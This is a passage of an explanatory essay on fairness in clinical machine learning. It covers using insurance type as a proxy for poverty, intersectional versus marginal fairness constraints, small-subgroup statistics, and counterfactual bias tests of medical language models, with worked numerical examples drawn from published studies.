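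They argue that a clinical model should include race only where there is evidence of a gain, but that hospitals should collect it either way to check performance. The GUIDE recommendations, discussed later under the question of who decides, also cover race in prediction models. In the invented emergency department, the hospital would test for a gain by training the model twice, with and without ethnicity, and comparing missed deaths and false alarms in each group. If no group clearly gains, nurses don't need to ask acutely ill patients for their ethnicity before running the model, and staff can record it later for the audit. This works only if the model's inputs are fixed fields, because a language model that reads the nurse's notes may receive the patient's ethnicity anyway.

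## Insurance type as a record of payment, age and access

American hospital records usually show who pays for a patient's care but seldom show the patient's income, so researchers often compare patients by insurance type to check whether a model works worse for poor people. Salarian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MedEqualizer*, counted age, gender and race as protected attributes and included insurance only as a stand-in for socioeconomic status. Other teams have applied fairness constraints directly to insurance type. Such constraints can shift care between old and young as well as between rich and poor, because most Americans change insurance at 65.

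### Who pays for whom

Medicare is the federal programme mainly for people aged 65 or over, but it also covers younger people with a disability, ALS or kidney failure, according to the US Office of Personnel Management. Medicaid is for people with low incomes, and each state has its own rules. The insurer Humana says pregnancy, disability and age can also affect eligibility. Private insurance usually comes through an employer. "Self-pay" means the hospital bills the patient, generally because they have no insurance.

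In 2024, employers' plans covered 53.8% of Americans for at least part of the year, Medicare 19.1% and Medicaid 17.6%, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Health Insurance Coverage in the United States*. Some people have two kinds at once. A poor 70-year-old may have both Medicare and Medicaid, but a dataset with a single insurance field can show only one.

In the US, 0.7% of people aged 65 or over are uninsured, compared with 11.6% of adults under 65, according to CDC's *Health Insurance Coverage Early Release of Estimates 2025*. CDC's *U.S. Uninsured Rate Unchanged in 2025* (2026) reports that 18.1% of adults under 65 were uninsured in states that have not expanded Medicaid to more people on low incomes, compared with 9.0% in states that have. The same low-paid worker could therefore be a Medicaid patient in one state and a self-pay patient in another. The uninsured share was 21.9% among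 Hispanic adults and 8.5% among white adults, so a constraint on insurance will partly act on ethnicity.

The people in each insurance group change as the law changes. Fortune (2026) cites an official estimate that Medicaid changes passed in 2025 could leave 10 million more people uninsured over a decade. In May 2026, the trade news site Healthcare Dive reported that one of the biggest changes, a work requirement for staying on Medicaid, had not yet taken effect. If a model is trained on data from 2020, the "self-pay" patients in that data may differ from the patients with that label in 2028.

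A patient's recorded insurance can also change during a hospital stay, for instance if staff help an uninsured patient apply for Medicaid. An uninsured patient who dies on the first night stays in the self-pay group, while one who survives for two weeks may leave as a Medicaid patient. Comparing death rates by the final entry would make being uninsured look more dangerous than it is, so a team should use the insurance recorded on arrival.

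### Comparing Medicare with private insurance

Suppose a model flags patients for a scan, and a hospital compares its sensitivity for Medicare and privately insured patients. Most of the Medicare patients are 65 or over, and the younger ones have disabilities. Most of the privately insured patients are under 65, and a few older ones are still working. Each cell in the table gives the number of patients with the condition whom the model flags.

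| Age | Medicare | Private |
|---|---|---|
| 65 and over | 144 of 180 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Under 65 | 6 of 20 (30%) | 45 of 90 (50%) |
| All | 150 of 200 (75%) | 61 of 110 (55%) |

The gap of 20 percentage points in favour of Medicare patients in the bottom row arises because the model detects the condition more easily in old people, and most Medicare patients are old. There is no gap among people aged 65 or over, and among younger people the model does worse for Medicare patients.

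If the hospital equalises sensitivity by lowering it to 55% for Medicare patients, the model will miss about 39 more Medicare patients with the condition. At least 33 of them will be 65 or over, because the model was flagging only six younger ones. If the hospital instead raises sensitivity to 75% for privately insured patients, the model has to flag about 21 more people with the condition, at least 17 of them under 65. Sensitivity for privately insured patients under 65 then rises to at least 69%, while it stays at 30% for disabled Medicare patients of the same age. This closes the overall gap between insurance types but almost doubles the only real gap, which is between these two younger groups.

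Comparing patients within age bands avoids this mistake but leaves small groups. With only 20 younger Medicare patients who have the condition, the 95% confidence interval for the 30% runs from about 15% to 52%. The hospital would need more data to be sure that the model performs poorly for them.

Novant Health, a hospital group in the south-eastern United States, has built a model with separate thresholds for patients with and without Medicare. *Preoperative prediction model for risk of readmission after total joint replacement surgery* (Digumarthi, Amin and colleagues, 2024) describes the model, which was trained on 38,581 hip, knee and shoulder replacements. It predicts whether a patient will return to hospital or an emergency department within 30 days, or be discharged to a nursing or rehabilitation facility. The patients' average age was 66.5 and about 60% had Medicare, so dividing them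 by Medicare status is close to dividing them at age 65.

The team first matched patients with and without Medicare on other characteristics and found that Medicare added about 3 percentage points to the risk, as did Medicaid. Matching can't fully separate Medicare from age when nearly everybody joins at 65. The team then chose thresholds to satisfy equalised odds by gender, Medicare status and Medicaid status, and built them into the score that staff see:

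x = predicted risk / the group's threshold

adjusted score = x / (x + 1)

If the threshold were 20% for Medicare patients and 10% for everyone else, a patient with a 25% risk would score 0.56 with Medicare and 0.71 without it. A patient's score could fall on their 65th birthday even if their health and home circumstances hadn't changed. The adjusted score is also no longer a probability, so a nurse who reads it as one will misjudge the patient's risk in both cases.

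### Chest X-rays of Medicaid patients

*CheXclusion* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared the sensitivity of X-ray models across insurance types, sexes, ages and races. A larger study, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), measured underdiagnosis, the share of patients with an abnormality whom the model labels as having no finding. Its insurance results come from 371,858 images of 65,079 patients at a Boston hospital, about 9% of them on Medicaid. Medicaid patients were underdiagnosed more often than the rest, as were women, Black and Hispanic patients, and people under 20. The researchers left out their Medicare results because age heavily confounded them.

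The groups with more underdiagnosis generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues take this as a sign that the models wrongly call these patients healthy, since a model that was just less accurate for them would make more errors of both kinds. But a model with correct risk estimates and a single threshold can produce the same pattern when a group has less disease, as happened with the younger patients in the statin example. Age differences are large in these images. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, which tested a newer model, found that underdiagnosis differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

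Age alone is unlikely to explain the higher underdiagnosis rate among Medicaid patients. Under-20s on Medicaid had one of the highest rates in the 2021 study, which suggests that Medicaid coverage is linked to underdiagnosis beyond the effect of being young. Comparing Medicaid and privately insured patients within each age band would test this better. The diagnoses also came from software that extracted them from radiologists' reports, and nobody had checked whether it was equally accurate for each group.

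An X-ray model can pick up signs of insurance type without being given that field. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that identified Medicaid patients with an AUROC of 0.70. Age alone predicted Medicaid status equally well, so the researchers suspected that the network was estimating age from the bones. *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types* (Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues, 2025) ruled out much of that explanation by using only people under 65 whose X-rays showed no disease. The best network distinguished public from private insurance with an AUROC of 0.70 in the Boston data and 0.68 in the Stanford data, while a model given only age, race and sex reached 0.59. Training on white patients alone made little difference in Boston.

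The image features that the network uses are still unknown. Blacking out any one of nine parts of the image barely changed its performance, so the signal is spread across the picture. Chen and colleagues think that poverty, stress and poor nutrition may leave traces in the body, though different X-ray machines could contribute. Body weight may also contribute, since the network built by Jabbour and colleagues recognised obesity with an AUROC of 0.91. "Public" patients under 65 include people who have Medicare because of a disability, so the signal may partly reflect illness that does not count as a finding on an X-ray.

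The signal matters because a model may use it as a shortcut. When Jabbour and colleagues trained a pneumonia model on images in which insurance type and pneumonia were perfectly correlated, it did worse on patients for whom the two were unrelated. A weaker correlation could arise at a hospital that X-rays its uninsured patients only when they are very ill.

### Different repairs for different groups

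Very ill patients often start antibiotics through a drip and later switch to tablets. Bolton, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Personalising intravenous to oral antibiotic switch decision making*, built models that estimate each day whether a patient is ready to switch. They trained the models on doctors' decisions in 8,694 intensive-care stays from Boston. A group passed their fairness test if the model's sensitivity for that group was no more than 10 percentage points below the overall figure and its false positive rate was no more than 10 points above.

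A simple model with five inputs failed for three groups: people aged about 90, Native Americans and Medicaid patients. The researchers then tried separate thresholds for each group under different fairness constraints. Requiring equal sensitivity fixed the failure for 90-year-olds, and requiring equalised odds fixed it for insurance type. No constraint worked for Native Americans, and the test set included only about 11 of them.

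The repair for 90-year-olds raised the false positive rate for people aged about 20 from 29% to 61%. The model would have suggested tablets on most of the days when doctors had kept these young patients on a drip. The age results need checking, though, because the published table gives 90-year-olds a sensitivity of 79%, which passes the test, and marks 70-year-olds as passing even though their sensitivity of 69% is too low.

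The failure for Medicaid patients was marginal. Sensitivity for them was 69%, against 80% overall, with a standard deviation of 17 points, so slightly different data could have produced a pass. The comparison group was also odd, because the dataset's only insurance categories were Medicaid, Medicare and "other", which presumably combined people with good private insurance and people with none.

A second model, with 37 inputs, passed for all three groups without any constraint, although it failed for people aged about 30 until the researchers equalised false positive rates. Better information about the patients improved fairness more than any of the constraints. Neither approach would correct the doctors' habits. If they kept Medicaid patients on drips longer than necessary, even a model with equal error rates would recommend the same.

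### Waiting times in Fort Worth

In *Evaluating fairness of machine learning prediction of prolonged wait times*, Wang, Sambamoorthi and colleagues (2025) used data from 173,856 moderately urgent visits by adults to a Texas emergency department. Their model predicted which patients would wait at least 30 minutes.

| | Waited 30 minutes or more | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
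| Uninsured | 52% | 83% | 35% |
| Insured | 46% | 77% | 26% |

They report an equalised odds difference of 0.13 between insured and uninsured patients, above the 0.1 limit they use to flag unfairness. The 0.13 seems to be roughly the sum of the gaps in sensitivity and false positive rate. Widely used fairness software takes the larger of the two gaps, which here is about 0.09 and would pass. A team should check which formula produced such a number before adopting a limit for it.

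Wang and colleagues consider missed long waits the main concern, and by that standard the gap favours uninsured patients. One would also expect such a gap in a group that waits longer. When the researchers changed every uninsured patient to insured and kept the other inputs the same, the overall results barely changed, so much of the gap probably comes from other variables. The strongest variables were how patients arrived and how crowded the department was. Equalising the error rates could make the model miss more of the uninsured patients' long waits, and it would not get anybody seen sooner. The 52% and 46% figures are more useful to a hospital manager than the gap.

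### One penalty for three attributes

Hooman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME*, trained intensive-care models with a penalty on ethnicity, insurance and age together. The data covered 33,721 patients, and half of them (50.9%) had Medicare, so the insurance penalty partly repeats the age penalty. FAME combines demographic facts, clinical measurements and doctors' notes, and gives more weight to whichever source produces more equal errors. It measures inequality with an index for each group:

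index = (group's error rate − overall error rate) / max(overall error rate, 1 − overall error rate)

If the model is wrong about 10% of all patients and 14% of Medicaid patients, the Medicaid index is 0.04 / 0.9, or about 0.044. FAME combines the groups' indices for each attribute by adding their squares, taking the square root and dividing by the number of groups. It then averages the results for the three attributes and uses that average in the training penalty.

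An error rate counts missed deaths and false alarms equally, so a model that misses ten deaths among 100 Medicaid patients and raises ten false alarms among 100 private patients has an index of zero for both groups. The formula also gives 458 self-pay patients the same weight as 17,163 Medicare patients. The test set held a fifth of the data, so it included about 92 self-pay patients, of whom perhaps nine died.

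Averaging across attributes can hide a loss in one of them. Compared with a simpler version, the full FAME model cut the combined index for ethnicity from 5.31% to 0.47%, but the index rose from 1.04% to 1.10% for insurance and from 0.99% to 1.85% for age.

Even these figures are doubtful, because they average three tasks and the result for one is implausibly good. FAME used data from the first 24 hours to predict whether a patient would stay at least seven days, with an AUROC of 1.00. The most likely explanation is that information from later in the stay leaked into the inputs. A model that makes almost no errors has almost no gaps between groups, so the leak would make FAME look fair as well as accurate. The results for predicting death are more believable. FAME had an AUROC of 0.94 and an average index of 0.44%, compared with 0.90 and 0.79% for a model without demographic inputs.

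### When later illness goes unrecorded

Insurance affects whether and where patients seek care after discharge, and so which later illnesses the hospital learns about. Suppose a hospital wants to telephone patients who are likely to fall seriously ill again within a month. It discharges 1,000 insured and 1,000 uninsured patients, and 200 in each group fall seriously ill within the month. All 200 of the insured patients return to the hospital, but only 100 of the uninsured patients do. The other 100 go to a free clinic or stay at home because they fear the bill.

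| | Insured | Uninsured |
|---|---|---|
| Fell ill and came back | 200 | 100 |
| Of these, flagged | 140 | 70 |
| Fell ill and did not come back | 0 | 100 |
| Of these, flagged | 0 | 20 |
| Sensitivity in the hospital's records | 70% | 70% |
| True sensitivity | 70% | 45% |

A constraint based on the hospital's records would leave this model unchanged, as it would a model that uses spending in place of illness. The hospital could discover the problem by phoning 200 randomly chosen uninsured patients after a month. About 40 would have fallen ill, but only 20 of them would appear in its records. Death registers and other hospitals' data can fill some of the gap more cheaply. The Novant model's records probably miss patients who went to a competitor's emergency department, in which case it has the same weakness.

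A constraint can help when the hospital records the outcome equally well for everyone. Deaths in hospital are a fairly safe example, because staff record them whoever pays. If the model underestimates uninsured patients' risk because they have few earlier tests on file, setting a minimum sensitivity for them would bring more of them to a doctor's attention. Ordering the missing tests would do the same and also improve the estimates. Either way, the care that follows has to be free, because flagging more uninsured patients for a visit they can't afford would improve the model's measured performance without improving their health.

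### Deprived areas in place of insurance

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues acknowledge that the insurance findings may not apply to other health systems. Where the state covers everyone, researchers usually compare patients by the deprivation of the area they live in. England's Index of Multiple Deprivation ranks neighbourhoods of about 1,500 people on income, employment, education, health, crime, housing and the local environment. Researchers can look up a patient's rank from a postcode alone, and unlike insurance type, it doesn't change suddenly at 65.

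The main limit of area deprivation is that it describes neighbourhoods rather than individual patients. Suppose 30% of people in the most deprived fifth of neighbourhoods have low incomes, compared with 10% elsewhere. The deprived fifth contains only 43% of all people with low incomes, and 70% of its residents do not have low incomes. A constraint that equalised sensitivity between deprived and other areas could miss most low-income patients, especially in the countryside, where rich and poor often share a postcode. Homeless people may have no postcode.

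The index also counts poor health as part of deprivation, so a team that uses it to explain differences in illness is partly using illness to explain illness. The income component alone is safer for that purpose. Denmark and Sweden can link medical records to each person's registered income, which is better still. Income can still mislead, since a pensioner with a low income and a paid-off house may be comfortable.

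### Auditing by insurance without a constraint

The argument for auditing by insurance type without imposing a constraint is that a gap between types can have many causes, which need different responses. A gap due to age needs no correction if the risk estimates are right, one due to missing follow-up needs phone calls to patients, and one due to a lack of earlier tests needs more testing. A constraint treats all of these gaps alike. It also ties the model to categories that Congress and the states keep redefining and that patients can move between within a week.

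The argument against relying on an audit alone is that nobody has to act on the results. Hospitals earn more from privately insured patients than from Medicaid patients, so they have little financial reason to fix a model that overlooks people on Medicaid. Insurance is also one of the few indicators of poverty recorded for almost every American patient, and waiting for a better one could mean doing nothing for years. A hospital also has more legal room to set a lower threshold for uninsured patients than for a racial group.

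Auditing is the better default, provided that the hospital decides in advance how large a gap will trigger an investigation and who must respond. The case for a constraint becomes strong when a gap persists between patients of the same age, staff record the outcome regardless of who pays, and better data are not expected. Even then, setting a minimum sensitivity for the badly served group is safer than requiring equality across all insurance types.

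The hypothetical emergency department could first compare privately insured, Medicaid and self-pay patients under 65, with disabled people on Medicare as a separate group. Among older patients, it could compare those who have only Medicare with those who also have Medicaid, which is the closest thing to a poverty marker at that age. It would need to find out what happened to some of the uninsured patients whom doctors sent home, because the model should predict a death at home two days later, but the hospital may have no record of it.

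## Constraining several attributes at once

A hospital may have good reasons to protect patients by ethnicity, age, sex and insurance type, and it can write a separate constraint for each. A model can satisfy all four constraints and still do badly for patients with a particular combination of these attributes.

### Equal by ethnicity and by sex

Suppose 580 patients have a condition that a model is meant to detect. The table shows how many of them it flags.

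| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 18 of 40 (45%) | 57 of 60 (95%) | 75 of 100 (75%) |
| White | 192 of 240 (80%) | 168 of 240 (70%) | 360 of 480 (75%) |
| All | 210 of 280 (75%) | 225 of 300 (75%) | 435 of 580 (75%) |

The model satisfies equal opportunity by ethnicity and by sex, yet it misses more than half of the Black women. It flags 12 fewer of them than the 30 it would flag at a sensitivity of 75%. It also flags 12 more Black men and 12 more white women than it would at that sensitivity, which keeps the overall sensitivity at 75% both for Black patients and for women.

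Researchers call a constraint on each separate attribute "marginal" because it applies only to the totals in the margins of such a table. An "intersectional" constraint applies to combinations of attributes, which are the four inner cells. If sensitivity is equal in every cell, it is also equal in the margins, because each total is an average of its cells. But sensitivity can be equal in the margins and still differ between cells, as in the table.

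For the same reason, the widest gap between cells is always at least as large as the widest gap between the totals. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports larger gaps in underdiagnosis between combinations of age, sex and race than between single groups. Some increase is almost inevitable, so what matters is whether it exceeds what chance would produce. It probably does in that study, because the groups with the 20-point gap had more than 25,000 X-rays each.

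### Emergency admissions at two Boston hospitals

The best clinical comparison of the two approaches is *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2025). Its models predicted early in an emergency visit whether doctors would admit the patient, so that staff could start looking for a bed. The data covered 160,016 visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, mostly by adults, and 22,222 visits to Boston Children's Hospital. The protected attributes were gender, race and ethnicity, though the Beth Israel records combine race and ethnicity in one field.

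The researchers compared ordinary models with models corrected for one attribute, for every attribute separately, or for every combination. They used two methods:

- **Multicalibration** adjusts a finished model. It looks for a group and a band of predicted risk, such as Asian women with predictions between 70% and 80%, where the average prediction is wrong by more than one percentage point. It corrects those predictions and repeats the search until it finds no more. It skips groups that make up less than 0.1% of the patients.
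- **FOMO** searches for models that combine good overall accuracy with the lowest possible miss rate in the worst-served group.

They repeated each experiment on 100 random splits of the data. The table gives averages across the combined groups.

| | No correction | Each attribute separately | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, adult hospital (percentage points) | 8.3 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
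| Calibration error, children's hospital (percentage points) | 11.1 | 8.6 | 8.0 |
| Miss rate, adult hospital | 14.2% | 13.2% | 12.5% |

At the children's hospital, correcting for combinations lowered the miss rate from 10.8% to 10.2%. The AUROC stayed within 0.01 of the ordinary model's throughout, so the correction sacrificed little accuracy, but its advantage over separate corrections was modest. For Black women at the adult hospital, correcting for combinations reduced calibration error from 10.2 to 8.9 points, but Lett and colleagues do not report a significantly lower miss rate for this group.

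The results for the smallest groups are much weaker than their p-values make them seem. For American Indian and Alaska Native boys who were not Hispanic, the miss rate fell from 13.4% with separate corrections to 10.3% with combined ones (p = 0.02). This group had 19 visits and 10 admissions in total, according to the supplement by Lett and colleagues. Each test set held half of the data, or about five of the admissions, so one missed admission would change the miss rate by about 20 points. The p-value reflects how consistently the result appeared when the researchers reshuffled the same 10 admissions, so it is weak evidence that the result would hold for new patients.

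The admission records may also contain label bias. Doctors admitted 11% of Black women and 36% of white women at the adult hospital. Much of that difference may reflect how ill the patients were, but some could come from doctors sending home Black women who needed to be admitted.

### Combining several fixes

A team could also apply several fairness methods to the same model. Souligne and colleagues built FairSelect to test this. Three of its 12 methods change the training data, five change the training process, and four adjust the finished model. In their stroke study of 11,160 people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, they measured gaps across the four combinations of race (Black or white) and gender.

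On synthetic data, single methods narrowed the equalised odds gap by an average of 0.018, and combinations by 0.033. On the stroke data, the gap narrowed in only 22.3% of runs with one method and 26.2% of runs with several. On average, it widened by 0.07 with one method and 0.16 with several.

The choice of model mattered more than most of the fixes. Before any fix, a random forest and an XGBoost model, both built from many decision trees, had the same AUROC of 0.824, but the random forest's gap was 0.063 and XGBoost's was 0.500. Comparing a few ordinary models takes little effort, and a team should do it before adding a constraint. The best combination of fixes reduced the random forest's gap to 0.014 and its AUROC to 0.813, though the best of so many attempts will look good partly by luck.

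Some of the gaps are hard to believe. A single decision tree had a gap of 1.000, which on the usual definition means it flagged every patient in one group and no comparable patients in another. The test set had 679 Black patients and about 350 strokes, so this gap suggests an error or a comparison of very few people.

### Whether fixing one attribute harms another

Neither study answers this question. Both report gaps between combined groups, but neither shows, for example, how a constraint on gender affected the gap between ethnic groups.

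Other research suggests that such harm does occur. *Enhancing Multi-Attribute Fairness in Healthcare Predictive Modeling* (2025) studied models for substance use disorder and deaths from sepsis. It found that correcting one attribute could widen gaps in others, while correcting several together gave more balanced results. In a test on photographs of faces, *Towards Group Fairness with Multiple Sensitive Attributes in Federated Foundation Models* (2025) narrowed the gender gap in a smile detector by 0.189 but widened the age gap by 0.033. In a clinic, the gap between young and old could grow if a model raised its sensitivity for women mainly by flagging more older women.

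Corrections can also narrow gaps they did not target. Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, studied 366,825 courses of medication for opioid addiction. Their corrections generally narrowed gaps in false positive rates between groups defined by both race and age, and between groups defined by both race and ethnicity. For single attributes, however, the gaps often narrowed because the model got worse for one or both groups, which is called levelling down. After constraining any attribute, a team should recalculate every group's error rates, including those for attributes it did not constrain.

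### One hundred and sixty cells

Five ethnic groups, four age bands, two sexes and four insurance types make 15 groups if a team examines each attribute separately. Combining the attributes makes 5 × 4 × 2 × 4 = 160 subgroups.

Twenty patients with the outcome in each cell are too few to estimate the model's sensitivity precisely. If the model flags 16 of the 20 in one cell, its estimated sensitivity there is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 58% to 92%.

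Comparing all 160 cells makes the problem worse. If the model's true sensitivity is 80% in every cell, chance alone will give about five cells a measured sensitivity of 60% or less and about two cells 100%. The highest and lowest measured sensitivities will typically be about 45 points apart. Measuring sensitivity to within 5 points in each cell would take about 250 events per cell. That is 40,000 events if they are spread evenly across cells, and more in practice because real patients never are.

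Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Balance*, encountered this problem with only 30 cells. They tested a model that predicts death in intensive care on 4,400 stays, divided by ethnicity, gender and insurance. The median cell had about 45 patients and five deaths. The model's sensitivity was 94% for Black women with Medicare (17 of 18 deaths) and 40% for Black women in the "other" insurance category (2 of 5), but the confidence intervals, 74% to 99% and 12% to 77%, overlap. Medicare patients are also older, so even a real gap might be due more to age than to insurance.

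*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) defines the resolution limit as the point at which sampling error exceeds the gap being measured. A constraint applied beyond this point makes the model fit noise in the training data, and predictions for patients may become less accurate to correct a gap that never existed.

### How categories change the verdict

Using broader categories is one way to get larger cells, but it can hide gaps in performance. Suppose a model catches 80% of events in people under 80 and 50% in people 80 or older, with 200 events among people aged 60–79 and 50 among those 80 or older. If a team groups everyone 60 or older together, the sensitivity for that group is 74%, only 6 points below that for younger patients, so the model passes if the limit is 10 points. Comparing patients under 80 with those 80 or older would show a 30-point gap in the same predictions.

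Racial categories involve the same choice. The opioid data had nine, but the researchers kept only Black and white patients because many of the other groups were small, so their results can't show whether the models were fair to patients in the other categories.

Merging small groups keeps the patients in the analysis but creates a group that is hard to interpret. At Boston Children's, the "other" race category was the largest, with 38% of visits, and included children whose race was unknown and families who declined to answer. Doctors admitted 10% of the Hispanic children in this category and 16% of the rest, so a single admission rate for "other" describes neither group. The adult analysis seems to have left such patients out, since the five named groups account for every visit.

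In the intensive-care study, 17% of patients in the "other" ethnic group died, compared with 10% of white patients. The sickest patients may have been recorded as "other" because staff could not ask them their ethnicity. At Stanford, by contrast, patients with no recorded race had unusually few heart attacks and strokes. Equalising error rates for a category like this may mostly correct for how staff recorded race or ethnicity. A team should report "unknown" separately from "other", try to fill in the missing answers, and avoid constraining either category.

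### Options when the cells are small

**A team can constrain few attributes and audit many.** It constrains only the attributes for which it has a clinical reason and enough data, then checks combinations of attributes without training on them. The software *meval* (2025) lets users set a minimum group size and limit how many attributes to combine, and it attaches a confidence interval to every result. *KAISEN* (2026) calculates several fairness measures and leaves the hospital to decide which gaps are unacceptable. An audit can't make the model worse, and a false alarm only takes time to investigate. The team can recheck a suspicious cell on the next year's patients. In the 160-cell example, a cell that scored 60% or less by bad luck has only about a 3% chance of doing so again. But a minimum group size excludes the rarest combinations, and nobody is obliged to fix the gaps an audit finds.

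**Pool information between cells.** Instead of judging a small cell by its own few events, the team combines them with what it would expect from similar patients:

pooled sensitivity = (events flagged in the cell + k × expected sensitivity) / (events in the cell + k)

The constant k sets how many events the expected sensitivity counts as. For the Black women with "other" insurance, an expected sensitivity of 80% and a k of 20 give (2 + 16) / 25, or 72%, instead of the observed 40%. If the model had flagged 40 of 100, the pooled figure would be 47%, because the larger sample would outweigh the expectation. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) uses a more formal version of this idea for small groups. It also warns that bootstrapping, a common way to calculate confidence intervals by resampling the data, is unreliable when samples are extremely small.

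Pooling produces fewer false alarms, but it assumes that a cell resembles its neighbours, and the cell for Black women in the first table does not. With an expected sensitivity of 75% and the same k, pooling raises their estimated sensitivity from 45% to 55%, which understates a real failure. The team should publish the raw counts next to the pooled figures.

One option is to **protect the worst-served group**, as FOMO did for miss rates. Like the Rawlsian rule described earlier, this gives no reason to level down. But when groups are small, chance largely decides which one looks worst, so a few patients missed by chance could change the whole model and cause false alarms for everyone else. Lett and colleagues saw a related problem with multicalibration. When they set very strict limits and included very small groups, the improvements in the training data did not fully carry over to new patients.

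*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes penalising only the part of a gap that chance can't explain. A gap of 20 points with a confidence interval from 5 to 35 counts as 5, and the same gap with an interval from −5 to 45 counts as zero. This prevents the model from fitting noise, but it gives the least protection to the smallest groups, whose gaps are the hardest to distinguish from chance. A hospital that uses this penalty still has to collect more data on those patients.

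For most hospitals, the safest starting point is to constrain few attributes and audit many, using pooled estimates for the smaller cells. Suppose the emergency department in our example has 40,000 visits a year and 3% of them end in death or intensive care within 48 hours. Those 1,200 events, divided among 160 cells, would average 7.5 each. The team could instead name five or six combinations with a plausible reason for concern, such as older patients who speak little English, before looking at any results, and combine several years of records to examine them.

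## Language models and the patient details that may change advice

The clinical models discussed so far take fixed inputs, so their developers know whether ethnicity or insurance type is among them. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can read a nurse's whole note, which may mention the patient's race, job or housing in passing. Developers can't remove those details by deleting a column, so they test whether the details change the answer.

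This counterfactual descriptor test applies counterfactual fairness, described earlier, to text. The tester copies a case, changes one patient detail and requires the model to give the same answer to both versions. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the two answers differ.

If a note describes a 30-year-old white man with chest pain, changing "white" to "Black" should not affect how soon a doctor sees him, but changing 30 to 80 should. A heart attack is far more likely at 80, and a model that treated the two ages alike would be dangerous. Because the test runs the same way for both changes, somebody must first list the details that should not affect the advice, which again means choosing protected attributes.

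Race can't go on that list for every purpose. QRISK3 would by design fail a test that swapped a patient's ethnicity, and so would the bowel cancer model that used race to make up for missing family histories. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) argues that fairness research focuses too much on treating groups identically. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) warns that forcing models to treat groups identically can produce serious factual errors.

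### Training a model to keep its answer

An early method turned the test into training. Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, started with about 1,500 medical questions and used a second model, Google's Gemini, as a teacher:

1. The teacher answers a question that contains no demographic details.
2. The teacher rewrites the question to include a gender, race or ethnicity drawn at random from a prepared list.
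3. The model in training answers the rewritten question twice.
4. Software compares both answers with the teacher's, and marks the one closer in meaning as preferred.
5. Training makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely.

The last step minimises this loss for each pair of answers:

loss = −log σ(β × w − β × l − γ)

Here w and l are the average log-probabilities per word or word fragment that the model gives to the preferred and the rejected answer. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, β is a scale, and γ is the margin by which the preferred answer should outscore the rejected one. With β = 2 and γ = 0.5, the loss is 0.74 when w = −1.0 and l = −1.2. If training changes w to −0.8 and l to −1.4, the loss falls to 0.40.

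Poulain and colleagues tried this on four small open models, two of them specialised for medicine. Before training, one medical model's probability of recommending a scan differed between demographic groups by more than 15 percentage points in 6 of 10 cases, and by 35 points in the worst case. After training, the gaps shrank for all four models, and their accuracy on 500 questions about biomedical research did not drop much.

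The method prefers whichever answer in a pair is closer to the teacher's, but Poulain and colleagues acknowledge that both answers may be fair, or both unfair. This makes the teacher's answer to a question with no demographics the standard for every patient. That works only if the right answer is the same for every patient, so the researchers tell users to check the questions first, and give pregnancy complications as a case where sex has to matter.

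They chose gender, race and ethnicity for general reasons. Models can learn spurious links between such attributes and health, and the existing test cases already varied race and gender. This is a sensible start, but it resembles the habit of studying whatever columns a public dataset contains. Adding age to the list without changing anything else would train the model to give an 80-year-old man the advice meant for a patient whose age is not given.

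### Teams of models in the emergency department

Some developers now have several copies of a model discuss a case before deciding, hoping the group will correct individual mistakes. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested whether this also corrects bias. They took 120 real emergency cases from Boston and added one word, so that "a 47-year-old male" became "a 47-year-old Black male" or "a 47-year-old White male". Five copies of a model each rated the patient's urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5, saw some of the others' ratings over two rounds, and passed their final ratings to another copy for a decision. The researchers tested four arrangements of which copies could see which others' ratings.

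The table compares the Black and white versions of the same cases. The first three columns cover the models' answers before any discussion, with 1,440 comparisons for each model. The last column gives the range, across the four arrangements, of the average gap in the team's decision.

| Model | Flip rate | More urgent when Black | More urgent when white | Team gap (urgency levels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
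| Qwen3 | 7.3% | 80 | 25 | 0.031–0.064 |
| Mistral | 10.6% | 127 | 26 | 0.019–0.069 |
| MedGemma | 8.1% | 93 | 24 | 0.039–0.058 |
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 | 26 | 0.025–0.042 |
| Llama | 7.6% | 99 | 11 | 0.039–0.061 |

In all 20 combinations of model and arrangement, the team rated the Black version as more urgent on average. A gap of 0.05 is equivalent to moving one patient in 20 up one level. That is small compared with the models' ordinary errors, since a single copy matched the hospital's recorded urgency in only 35% to 44% of cases. But unlike those errors, the gap depends on a word that should be irrelevant.

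Telling the final copy to ignore race changed the gap by no more than about 0.02, in either direction. Deleting race from that copy's text did no better, because the ratings it received already reflected race. Asking every copy to set aside stereotypes widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. The models' explanations would not have exposed the problem either. In a further run with two of the models, Wang and colleagues examined 1,983 explanations from cases where the two versions got different decisions, and none mentioned race.

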